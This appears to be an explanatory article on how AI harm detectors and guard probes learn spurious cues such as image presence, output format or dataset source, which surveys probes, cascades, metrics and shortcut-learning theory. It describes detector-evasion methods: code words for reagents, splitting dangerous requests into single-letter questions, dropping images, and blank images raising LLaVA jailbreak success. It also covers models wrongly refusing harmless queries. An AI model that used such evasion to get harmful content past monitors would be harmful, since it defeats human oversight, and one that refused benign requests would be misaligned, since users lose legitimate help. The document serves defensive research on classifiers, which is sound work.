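# Spurious cues in safety classifiers: when a harm detector learns image presence or output format instead of harmfulness

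## What a harm detector is and what counts as a spurious cue

A harm detector, or safety classifier, is a model that labels a prompt, a response or both as harmful or benign. Companies that run large language models use these detectors to catch, for instance, requests for help with a biological weapon. Most detectors learn from examples labelled harmful or benign, so they can pick up any difference between the two groups, including one that has nothing to do with harm.

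Suppose a developer trains a harm detector on harmful prompts that all include an image and benign prompts that are all plain text, and it learns to tell the two groups apart perfectly. A user then uploads a holiday photo and asks "Where is this?", and the detector flags the request, even though both the photo and the question are harmless. It has learned to detect whether a prompt includes an image, regardless of what the image shows. Image presence is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make an input harmful or benign.

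### Kinds of detector

The most direct design is a guard model, a separate language model that developers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) to detect harm. It reads the text of the conversation and, if it accepts images, those too. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the main model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the main model is still writing. Attackers had got the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, and an answer in that code looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't read the prompt.

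Guard models are expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that using one Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, to screen inputs for a larger one, 3.5 Sonnet, adds about 25% to the cost. A probe, which avoids most of this cost, is a small classifier that developers train on the hidden states of another model, usually the one they want to protect. A hidden state is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The main model already computes these vectors to answer, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. In the paper's tests on prompts about biological weapons, simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

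Developers can train an anomaly detector on benign inputs alone, and it flags inputs that differ from them. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The detector uses no hidden states from the model it protects. It converts the prompt's text and image into vectors with CLIP, a separate encoder, and scores how close those vectors are to a bank of unsafe concepts that GPT-4o generated from content policies. A second network, trained only on safe inputs, reconstructs those scores. JailDAM flags an input when the reconstruction error is large, because a large error means the input does not resemble the safe ones.

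Some detectors fall between these types. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reads hidden states as a probe does but trains no classifier. It measures how strongly the final token's hidden states point towards refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

Deployed systems run detectors in stages. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard model. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries; Anthropic reports 0.38% for its first generation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are classified as attacks, and a language model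 checks the rest.

The choice of cascade affects how much damage a spurious cue can do. Under Anthropic's arrangement, a holiday photo that the first probe flags gets a second check. With two thresholds, the photo gets a second check only if its score falls between them, so a cue that pushes the score above the upper threshold prevents that check.

### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is one line of arithmetic:

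score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and benign ones near 0. The developer then picks a threshold and treats any input that scores above it as harmful.

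A language model produces one hidden state per prompt token at every layer, so a detector's developer has to choose which to use. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in using the last prompt token's state at the last layer. The last token is used because attention updates each token's state with information from the tokens before it, so only the last state can carry information about the whole prompt. That state is also available before the model starts its answer. Other developers use a middle layer, or pool the states of many tokens, as Kramár and colleagues do.

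The "last" token can mean different positions, because chat models place a few fixed tokens after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared a probe at the user's final token with one at the last of these fixed tokens. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, accuracy rose from 43% at the first position to 65% at the second. On another dataset, it fell from 71% to 29%. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append a short instruction to classify the input and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction.

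Nothing in the formula ties the score to harm. The vector h also reflects the prompt's language, length and layout, and training can give weight to any of these. Suppose that including an image always shifts h by the same vector d. Every image then adds w · d to the sum. If "Where is this?" on its own gives a sum of −2, it scores 0.12 and passes. If w · d is 3 after training, adding any photo raises the sum to 1 and the score to 0.73, which is over a threshold of 0.5. Real hidden states do not shift this neatly, but a roughly constant shift would have a similar effect. David and Fomin claim that their method makes probes transfer better to new datasets, but they expressly do not claim that a probe measures true harmfulness.

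### False positives, AUROC and distribution shift

The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags as harmful. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 benign prompts has a rate of 2%. This rate is an average over whatever benign inputs the tester used, so it can hide a spurious cue. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 prompts include an image and that the detector flags all ten, along with ten others. The overall rate is still 2%, but the rate among prompts with images is 100%. Similarly, Anthropic's deployment could refuse every harmless query of a type that makes up one in 10,000, and those refusals would account for only a fifth of its 0.05% rate. Anthropic reports no such pattern, but an overall rate could not reveal one.

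AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign inputs score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four harmful–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

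AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but can be misleading when judging whether one is fit for use. Suppose that of 1,000 benign inputs, 20 include an image and score higher than every harmful input, while the other 980 score lower than every harmful input. The AUROC is high, at 0.98. But a developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% has to set the threshold above all the harmful inputs, so the detector catches none of them. For this kind of reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a version of AUROC that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. David and Fomin report the share of attacks that a probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%, alongside AUROC.

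Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later used on. In the holiday-photo illustration, none of the benign training prompts included an image. If 300 of every 1,000 benign prompts include one after launch, and the detector flags each of them, the false positive rate rises from 0% to 30% without any change to the detector.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested the detector JailDAM with added kinds of benign data that it had not seen before, including questions about medical images. AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, fell from 95% to 57%, while the detector still caught about 95% of the attacks. Adding benign inputs lowers precision to some extent anyway, but AUROC does not depend on the ratio of benign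 inputs to attacks, so its fall shows that the detector was worse at telling the two classes apart on the expanded data.

Fomin measured the effect on probes with a collection of 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when the test and training examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a feature that identified the dataset would often predict the label. However, David and Fomin point out that, in the earlier study, the isolated dataset-specific features did not causally account for the gap. A drop under distribution shift is therefore a reason to suspect a spurious cue, but does not prove that there is one.

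### The definition

Let y be the label and let c be some feature of the input, such as image presence. Then c is a spurious cue for y when two conditions hold:

1. In the training data, c is associated with y. That is, the share of harmful examples among inputs with c differs from the share among inputs without it.
2. Changing c alone, with everything else about the input held fixed, does not change whether the input is harmful.

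For the first condition, suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 900 of them with an image, and 1,000 benign prompts, 100 of them with an image. Then 90% of the prompts with an image are harmful, compared with 10% of those without one, so a detector can use image presence to predict harmfulness even though the association is imperfect.

Neither condition depends on the detector, so a training set may contain a spurious cue that a particular detector doesn't use. However, detectors tend to learn a cue that is easier to pick up than harmfulness itself. Showing whether a detector relies on the cue requires crossed tests, which vary the cue and harmfulness independently.

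*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in studying vision-language models that refuse too much. It calls a feature core if it contributes to the fundamental meaning of a query, and spurious if it does not. Its example of a spurious feature is the opening word of a request. A model that had learned to link "Share" with refusal turned down harmless requests that began with it. Its example of a core feature is the word "crime", but here the two definitions can give different results. In a request for the plot of a crime novel, "crime" is central to the meaning, but replacing it with "romance" would make the request no safer. Condition 2 is based on harm, which is what the label is supposed to track.

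Three other problems can look much like a spurious cue from the outside. One is label noise, where some labels are wrong, as when an annotator marks the holiday photo as harmful by mistake. A spurious cue can arise even when every label is correct, as in the invented training set, where relabelling would have changed nothing.

A detector that overfits to individual examples memorizes them, so it does well on the prompts in its training set and badly on new ones from the same source. Developers catch this by testing on held-out prompts. That test misses a spurious cue because the held-out prompts share the cue. Fomin's probes, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from familiar datasets but had trouble on unfamiliar ones.

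JailDAM fails on medical images for yet another reason. Its training data contained no harmful examples, so no feature could distinguish harmful inputs from benign ones, and condition 1 cannot apply. The detector treated unfamiliar inputs as harmful. The user sees the same wrong refusal, but removing a misleading association from the training set would not fix it, because the training set contained no such association.

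Some features predict the label because they contribute to the harm. The content of an image is often one of them, and a detector should use it.

### Two hard cases

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?". The question is harmless without the picture, but this doesn't show that image presence itself affects harm and so fails condition 2, because deleting the picture also removes its content. The harm comes from what the picture shows, taken together with the question. If the picture showed a flat-pack bookcase instead, the prompt would still include an image and the same words, but it would be harmless. Adding a blank square to a harmless text question also leaves it harmless. A fair test of condition 2 for image presence therefore has to use a picture that contributes nothing of its own.

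In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from images and captions that are each benign alone and harmful only when put together. If a developer fixed the holiday-photo problem by making the detector ignore images, the detector would miss these cases.

It is harder to say whether output format, the form the answer must take, is a spurious cue. A multiple-choice question about one step in making a nerve agent might ask for a single letter, or the same question might ask for a full explanation. Whether this change affects harmfulness depends on what the label describes. If the label describes the subject of the prompt or the user's aim, the request is dangerous in both formats and the format makes no difference. If it describes the response, the format matters a great deal, because one letter out of four conveys at most two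 bits of information, while free text could set out the whole procedure.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* used a standard of the second sort in its red-teaming, where people tried to break the system. A response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria in a detailed rubric as an unguarded model's answer. A single-letter answer could hardly do that, but a patient attacker could ask forty questions with single-letter answers, and Cunningham and colleagues document attacks that break a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces.

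Under this definition, whether output format is a spurious cue therefore depends on what the label describes and which inputs the claim covers. For benign subjects, it clearly is one. A question about capital cities is harmless whether the reply is one letter or a paragraph, so a detector that flags it because it asks for one letter is using a spurious cue, however one settles the nerve agent case.

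## Why training favours an easy cue over harmfulness

If image presence helps predict the labels, a detector that uses it makes fewer errors on the training set than one that doesn't. Training minimizes these errors, so it favours the detector that uses the cue. An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy the cue adds and who is affected by the errors it causes.

### A worked example

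Suppose that each input has a harm signal h, a single number for how harmful the content looks. For harmful inputs, h follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. Benign inputs have mean −1 and the same standard deviation, so the two groups overlap. Half of the training inputs are harmful. An image comes with 95% of the harmful inputs and 5% of the benign ones. Within each group, h has the same distribution with or without an image.

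A detector that uses only h does best by flagging every input with h above 0. It catches 84% of the harmful inputs and passes 84% of the benign ones, so its accuracy is 84%.

To use the image as well, the detector needs the log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the input is to be harmful than benign. The contribution of h is the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities:

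((h + 1)² − (h − 1)²) / 2 = 2h

An image is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as common among harmful inputs as among benign ones, so it contributes ln(19), about 2.94. The absence of an image contributes −2.94. Because h and image presence are independent within each group, the contributions add up:

log-odds with an image = 2h + 2.94

log-odds without an image = 2h − 2.94

A detector that uses only these two features makes the fewest errors if it flags every input whose log-odds are positive. It then flags inputs with images when h is above −1.47, and inputs without images only when h is above 1.47. A probe can compute this rule exactly because a probe is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid.

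| Kind of input | Share of training set | Flagged when the detector uses images | Flagged when it uses only h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with image | 47.5% | 99.3% | 84% |
| Harmful, no image | 2.5% | 32% | 84% |
| Benign, with image | 2.5% | 68% | 16% |
| Benign, no image | 47.5% | 0.7% | 16% |

Training accuracy is now about 96%, up from 84%. Most of that comes from the cue, because flagging every input with an image and no others would give 95%. The detector wrongly flags 68% of benign inputs with images and misses 68% of harmful inputs without images. The overall false positive rate is only 4% because benign inputs with images are rare in this training set.

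If the developer balances the training set, so that images are equally common in both groups, and retrains, an image contributes ln(1) = 0 and the best rule is to flag inputs with h above 0. Accuracy falls to 84%, and the false positive rate on benign inputs with images falls from 68% to 16%. Comparing the two accuracy figures would lead the developer to pick the wrong detector. Testing both detectors on the same balanced data, with images on half of each group, would reveal the mistake, because the detector that uses images gets only 66% right there.

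*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that when the feature that should decide the label is noisy, the best classifier on the training data must also use the spurious feature, and that it stops doing so as the noise vanishes. Likewise, in the worked example, if the standard deviation of h is 0.5 instead of 1, the best detector flags 10% of benign inputs with images, and if it is 0.25, about one in 7,000. But even a very good harm signal does not solve the problem when the cue is perfect too, and often does not when the cue is imperfect.

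### When every harmful input has an image

In the extreme case, every harmful training input has an image and no benign one does. Suppose also that whether an input is harmful can always be determined from its content. Then "flag harmful inputs" and "flag inputs with images" both give the correct label for every training example. Each rule assigns probability 1 to every correct label, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more data of the same kind won't change it. To tell the rules apart, the developer needs an input to which they give different labels, such as a holiday photo or a dangerous request in plain text.

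When several rules fit a dataset equally well, something other than the data determines which rule the detector learns. The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). In one experiment in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the researchers brightened all the dog pictures in a training set and darkened all the cat pictures, and the network classified by brightness alone.

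*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes training several classifiers at once on an underspecified dataset, each of which must fit the labels but differ from the others on new inputs. The developer then uses a few labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used to choose which one to keep. More training examples can't settle that choice if the cue and the true feature always match in them. When the two matched perfectly in training, four labels from the new setting gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128.

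There is a way to calculate when more data does help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule that minimizes

bits to describe the rule + N × (excess bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples and the excess bits measure how badly the rule predicts the labels. In the limiting case neither rule has any excess bits, so the learner picks the shorter rule at every N. If "has an image" takes fewer bits to describe than "is harmful", it always wins.

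With enough examples, a learner can switch from an imperfect cue to the harm rule. Suppose the harm rule predicts labels perfectly but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue. Encoding the labels with a cue that matches them 95% of the time takes about 0.29 extra bits per label, so an idealized learner switches to the harm rule after roughly 35,000 examples. If the cue matches 99.9% of the time, the learner switches after roughly 880,000. Marty and colleagues tested this model of learning on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. They found that as the amount of data grew, neural networks switched features in the predicted order.

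### Why networks learn the simpler feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. The worked example explains shortcuts that improve prediction on the training data, but networks also learn shortcuts that make their predictions worse.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. In one experiment, each training image paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify by the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their predictions. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only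 on the vehicles.

In another experiment, they gave small networks one simple feature that predicted 95% of labels and several complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex features and got 100%. This is the clearest evidence that networks don't prefer simple features only because those features predict well, since the preference lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. A similar preference in a safety classifier would favour image presence, which is about as simple as a feature can be, over harmfulness, which depends on what the words and pictures mean.

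Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. They assume the network is trained with the hinge loss on synthetic data in which one feature needs a single threshold, another needs two, and the rest are noise. The trained network relies almost entirely on the single-threshold feature, although both predict the label perfectly.

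LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for the logistic loss, which developers commonly use for classifiers. In their data, the label depends on whether two binary features differ, so neither feature alone predicts it. Gradient descent on small random batches first learns a third feature, the cue, which then suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of input dimensions d grows, accuracy approaches 0% on the examples where the cue points to the wrong label, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the cue were absent.

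The proof requires those counterexamples to become rarer than 1/log(d), so it applies only to nearly perfect cues. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, when the share of counterexamples stayed constant and was large enough, the network later learned the real rule, but some of its units continued to use the cue.

The loss function helps explain the suppression. Under logistic loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. At the start of training, a harmful input, labelled 1, might score 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Once the detector has learned the image cue and scores the same input at 0.99, the gap is 0.01, so the input has a fiftieth of its original effect. The detector now learns very little from the input's content, even though that content could still help it recognise harm.

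*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that strengthening one feature can reduce how much a network learns about another. The proof assumes a two-class problem, a very wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights, and two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The effect also appeared in the paper's experiments outside those conditions.

The same arithmetic can also work against the cue. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once the examples that fit the cue have almost no effect on the weights, the counterexamples cause most of the remaining change. In a capable model, that can be enough to overcome the preference for the simple feature. If this holds for harm detectors, a few harmless photos in the training set could help more than their number suggests, provided that training continues long enough. A training set with no harmless photos would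 lack these counterexamples.

### Why a linear probe can prefer the larger feature

Simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, explains little about a linear probe, because the probe applies a single threshold to a weighted sum and so can only use the simplest kind of feature. Which features the probe favours depends on how far each one moves the hidden state.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The result holds when some linear rule separates the two groups perfectly and training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights).

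In the limiting case, if harmfulness sets one coordinate of the hidden state to +1 or −1 and image presence sets another to +3 or −3, the max-margin weights are proportional to those sizes, at 0.1 for harm and 0.3 for the image. A harmless photo then scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which is positive, so the probe flags it. If the sizes were reversed, the photo would pass. This mechanism differs from the one in Shah and colleagues' networks, which learned the simple feature even though using every feature would have given a larger margin.

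A classifier can still rely on the cue when its training set includes counterexamples. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that if the training set contains all four combinations of the two features, the max-margin solution gives the cue no weight, however rare some combinations are. But in practice training stops after a finite time, and hidden states have many more than two coordinates. Either fact is enough for the classifier to give the cue weight.

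Stopping early matters because the first training steps can favour the cue. If the cue has size B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, those steps increase its weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. With p = 0.95 and B = 3, that is 2.7, compared with 1 for the harm coordinate. Later steps reverse this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's influence relative to the true feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is training time. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they took a balanced dataset and copied the examples that fit the cue until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied on the cue more, even though the copies added no new information.

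*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar expression for a linear model trained on two features, a cue and the true feature. The cue dominates when its strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the strength of the true feature, where p is the rate at which the cue agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the true feature to dominate.

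A probe with extra coordinates can use them to memorize the examples where the cue is wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate always gave the correct label, another was a cue ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. When the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, although the first coordinate still always gave the correct label. The model had used the cue for most training examples and fitted the remaining hundred or so through chance patterns in the noise.

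Max-margin solutions provably favour the easy cue when counterexamples, where the cue points to the wrong label, make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise coordinates, and the cue is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, so adding data until the examples outnumber the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid relying on the cue.

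Theoretical results differ on which models favour easy cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that how easily a model can extract a feature may matter more than how well the feature predicts the label. It derives this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units but not for a linear model, whereas Puli and colleagues derive theirs for a linear model under different assumptions.

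None of these experiments trained a harm detector, either. A guard model starts from a language model that has learned much about meaning, and a probe reads hidden states in which harmfulness may already be a large, simple feature. If so, the same theory predicts that the detector would rely less on the cue. Only measurements on real detectors, such as the image measurements in the next section, can show how large the harmfulness and cue features are.

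### Is the cue useful evidence?

If attackers send images more often than other users, image presence is evidence of harm, and a detector that ignores it will make more mistakes than necessary. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), which proposes a method for suppressing simple features, likewise acknowledges that a simple feature may be the best predictor available in some datasets.

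Whether the objection holds depends on where the association comes from. Puli and colleagues call a feature stable if it relates to the label in the same way across settings. Suppose a developer takes harmful examples from a collection of image-based attacks and benign ones from text-only chat logs, then adds a few exceptions to each. The 95% and 5% figures would then reflect which files the developer combined, and there would be no reason to expect them in real traffic.

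An association between images and harm can be real but much weaker than it is in the training set. Suppose that in real traffic 60% of harmful inputs and 30% of benign ones have images, and, for simplicity, that half of all inputs are harmful. An image is then twice as common among harmful inputs, so it should add ln(2), or 0.69, to the log-odds. The detector from the worked example adds 2.94. Because it gives the image too much weight, it gets only 76% of inputs right on this traffic, while a detector that uses only h gets 84%.

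A detector that used the correct ratio would have the highest accuracy, at 85%. That gain of about one percentage point would greatly change which inputs get refused. The false positive rate would be 26% for benign inputs with images and 10% for those without, compared with 16% for both if the detector used only h. An image on its own is even less informative when harmful inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, an image that doubles the odds of harm raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%.

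The association is also unlikely to stay stable once attackers notice that the detector uses it. In the worked example, harmful requests get past the detector 0.7% of the time with an image and 68% of the time without one. Attackers who can put the request into words therefore have a strong reason to leave the image out. As more of them do so, images become less common among harmful inputs, and the evidence that justified using the cue disappears.

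A larger training set won't necessarily teach the detector the correct ratio either. Marty and colleagues show that with enough data, their idealized learner adopts the most accurate rule for the training mixture, even if that rule involves inferring each example's source and using that source's pattern of labels. Such a rule can fail on inputs from a new source. Fomin's collection of 18 datasets is a mixture of this kind.

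A developer who wants to use a real base rate can keep it separate from the learned harm score. In the worked example, the developer would train on balanced data to get 2h, then add 0.69 if there is an image and subtract 0.56 if there isn't. Both numbers come from measurements of current traffic. The developer can update them when the traffic changes, or set them to zero if one percentage point of accuracy doesn't justify the extra refusals for people who send photos.

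## Image presence as a cue

A prompt with a photo differs from a plain text prompt in several ways, and a detector could use any of them. The first is that an image is present, and the second is what the image shows. The third is how the image and text combine, as when "this" in "How to assemble this?" refers to a weapon in the photo. The fourth is the source dataset, which leaves traces such as a typical subject, picture style or way of phrasing questions. Of these, only the image's content and its combination with the text can make a request harmful, so image presence and dataset source are spurious cues whenever they predict the label.

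These features tend to change together. A developer who compares text-only chat with image-based attacks changes all four at once, so a high score on that comparison doesn't show which of them the detector used. Separating them takes narrower comparisons:

| Feature | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Image presence | The same text with no image and with a blank one |
| Image content | The same text with two different pictures |
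| Combination | The same pictures and texts, paired differently |
| Dataset source | Similar requests and pictures from two collections |

Only comparing a detector's outputs with no image and with a blank image gives direct evidence of whether it uses image presence as a cue. Other results can be consistent with the detector using this cue, but they can't establish that it does.

### How an image reaches the last token

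A vision-language model typically cuts a picture into patches and uses an image encoder to compute a vector for each patch. It converts these vectors to the size of its word vectors and places them in the sequence as image tokens, next to the text tokens. In the ten models that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, both kinds of token pass through the same attention layers, so the last prompt token can take in information from the picture just as it does from the words.

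In simplified form, an attention layer adds to the last token's hidden state a weighted average of vectors from the tokens up to that point. Suppose the image tokens receive a share a of the weight. The layer then adds

(1 − a) × (text average) + a × (image average)

Without the image, it would add the text average alone. If the text tokens' vectors and relative weights stay the same, the image changes the result by

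a × (image average − text average)

Part of the image average depends on the picture. But all pictures pass through the same encoder and conversion, so their vectors may also share a component that even a blank square would contribute. That component would produce roughly the constant shift assumed in the earlier probe example.

A probe can detect image presence if, along some direction, this common shift is large compared with the other differences between inputs. The argument makes that plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because real models have many layers, with several attention heads in each and non-linear steps in between, and the shift could grow or vanish as it passes through them.

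### What blank and noise images reveal

Li and colleagues started from 472 harmful requests and tested three kinds of text: the request itself, an unrelated safe question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. They paired each kind of text with each of eight image conditions: no image, a blank white square, random noise, a harmless photo from COCO, a harmful image, and the harmful request written out as a picture in three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

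The table gives refusal rates for the safe questions, where nearly every refusal is a mistake. The first column is the average of the published figures for the ten models.

| Image attached to a safe question | Ten-model average | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Blank | 4.6% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Noise | 7.2% | 18.0% | 4.7% |
| Harmless photo | 13.9% | 37.1% | 8.8% |
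| Harmful image | 18.0% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Harmful request in plain print | 29.2% | 59.9% | 54.5% |

Adding a blank image to a prompt that had none tests the effect of image presence directly, and it raised the refusal rate by only two percentage points on average. Nearly half of that increase comes from Qwen3-VL-2B. In five of the ten models, the rate changed by less than one point, which could be chance with about 470 answers per condition. Image presence alone can therefore make a particular model refuse much more often, but it had little effect on most of these models.

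Random noise has no more meaningful content than a blank square, but it raised the average by 4.6 points. Images without meaningful content still differ in appearance, so testing one kind is not enough to measure the effect of image presence.

Harmless photos raised refusals by 11 points. If the blank square gives a fair estimate of the effect of image presence, that effect accounts for only about two of these points, and harm accounts for none. A likely cause of the rest is that the questions were unrelated to the photos. A model might answer that the picture doesn't contain the information, and the judge might count that as a refusal. This effect would come from the combination of question and photo. A tester who compared only plain text with photos would wrongly attribute all 11 points to image presence.

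Harmful content added another four points on average, but InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the harmless photo than with the harmful one. Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, responded strongly to what the picture showed and hardly at all to a blank square.

Adding a blank image to the harmful requests barely changed the average refusal rate, which was 92.5% with the image and 92.6% without it. But the rate rose from 86% to 96% in Qwen3-VL-2B and fell from 79% to 72% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Li and colleagues suggest that image tokens put Qwen3-VL-2B into a stricter mode. They tested only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which left little room for increases in other models.

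All of these figures measure the models' own refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. The most vulnerable to this cue seem to be methods such as HiddenDetect, which scores hidden states by how strongly they point towards refusal words. If a blank square moves a model towards refusal, it would probably also raise HiddenDetect's score. In a model like GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the square might lower the score instead. A trained probe could learn to ignore the shift or to rely on it, depending on its training set.

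### Neurons that track the dataset

The same study contains a good example of dataset source being mistaken for harmfulness. Li and colleagues searched each model for individual neurons that cause refusals. They used a linear probe to find candidates, then set each candidate to its average value on safe inputs and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse harmful inputs.

Every picture came with the same neutral instruction, so image presence and wording were identical for harmful and harmless examples. However, the harmful pictures came from safety datasets, 82.5% of them from BeaverTails-V, while the harmless ones came from general photo collections.

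The search found between zero and nine neurons per model, and only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Disabling that neuron cut refusals by 40 percentage points on held-out pictures from the sources used in the search, but had no effect on a test set with pictures from other sources. Across the eight models where the search found neurons, the median effect was 17 points on pictures from the original sources. In seven of those models, the effect on the test set from other sources was under four points. Li and colleagues conclude that these neurons appear tied to surface features of the pictures used to find them.

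Holding image presence constant therefore doesn't force a method to find harm. It can find the next available cue instead.

### Does the representation-shift result contradict this?

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, measure what an image does to the hidden state directly. For each input they subtract the last token's state without the image from its state with the image:

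Δh = h(image and text) − h(text alone)

They found that the part of this shift they studied stayed near zero for harmless inputs. This initially seems to count against the image-presence account, which requires images to shift harmless inputs too.

Wei and colleagues split harmful prompts with images into those the model refused and those it answered. They defined a unit vector d pointing from the average hidden state of the refused group to that of the answered group. If Δh is the change in hidden state caused by the image, the dot product Δh · d measures how far the image moves an input towards the answered group. Dividing by the length of Δh makes layers comparable. In the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the resulting value was higher for successful attacks than for refused ones.

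A value near zero means the shift doesn't point along d, but the shift can still be large. Suppose d is (1, 0) and an image moves the hidden state by (0.1, 3). The part along d is 0.1, or about 3% of the total, but a probe with its weight on the second coordinate picks up the full 3. Hidden states in models of this size have about 4,000 coordinates, and two random directions with that many coordinates are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. Any image effect unrelated to d would therefore give a value near zero.

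The way Wei and colleagues construct d also tends to exclude image presence, because both groups of prompts had images. If every image adds the same vector, that vector is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The result is compatible with a probe detecting image presence, but it counts against the narrower claim that images push harmless prompts towards the state in which LLaVA answers harmful ones. How much an image shifts the score of a probe with weights w is given by w · Δh, averaged over harmless inputs. Wei and colleagues also propose a defence that subtracts the component along d from the hidden state. Since the shift in harmless inputs has almost no component along d, the defence would leave any image-presence signal in them nearly intact.

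In the same paper, adding a blank image to harmful prompts raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on HADES, a dataset of harmful requests. This is direct evidence that image presence alone changes LLaVA's behaviour. The model refused less often with the image, the opposite of the change in Qwen3-VL-2B. Image content also mattered. When Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with noise and then reduced it in steps, both the shift along d and the jailbreak success rate rose as the pictures became clearer.

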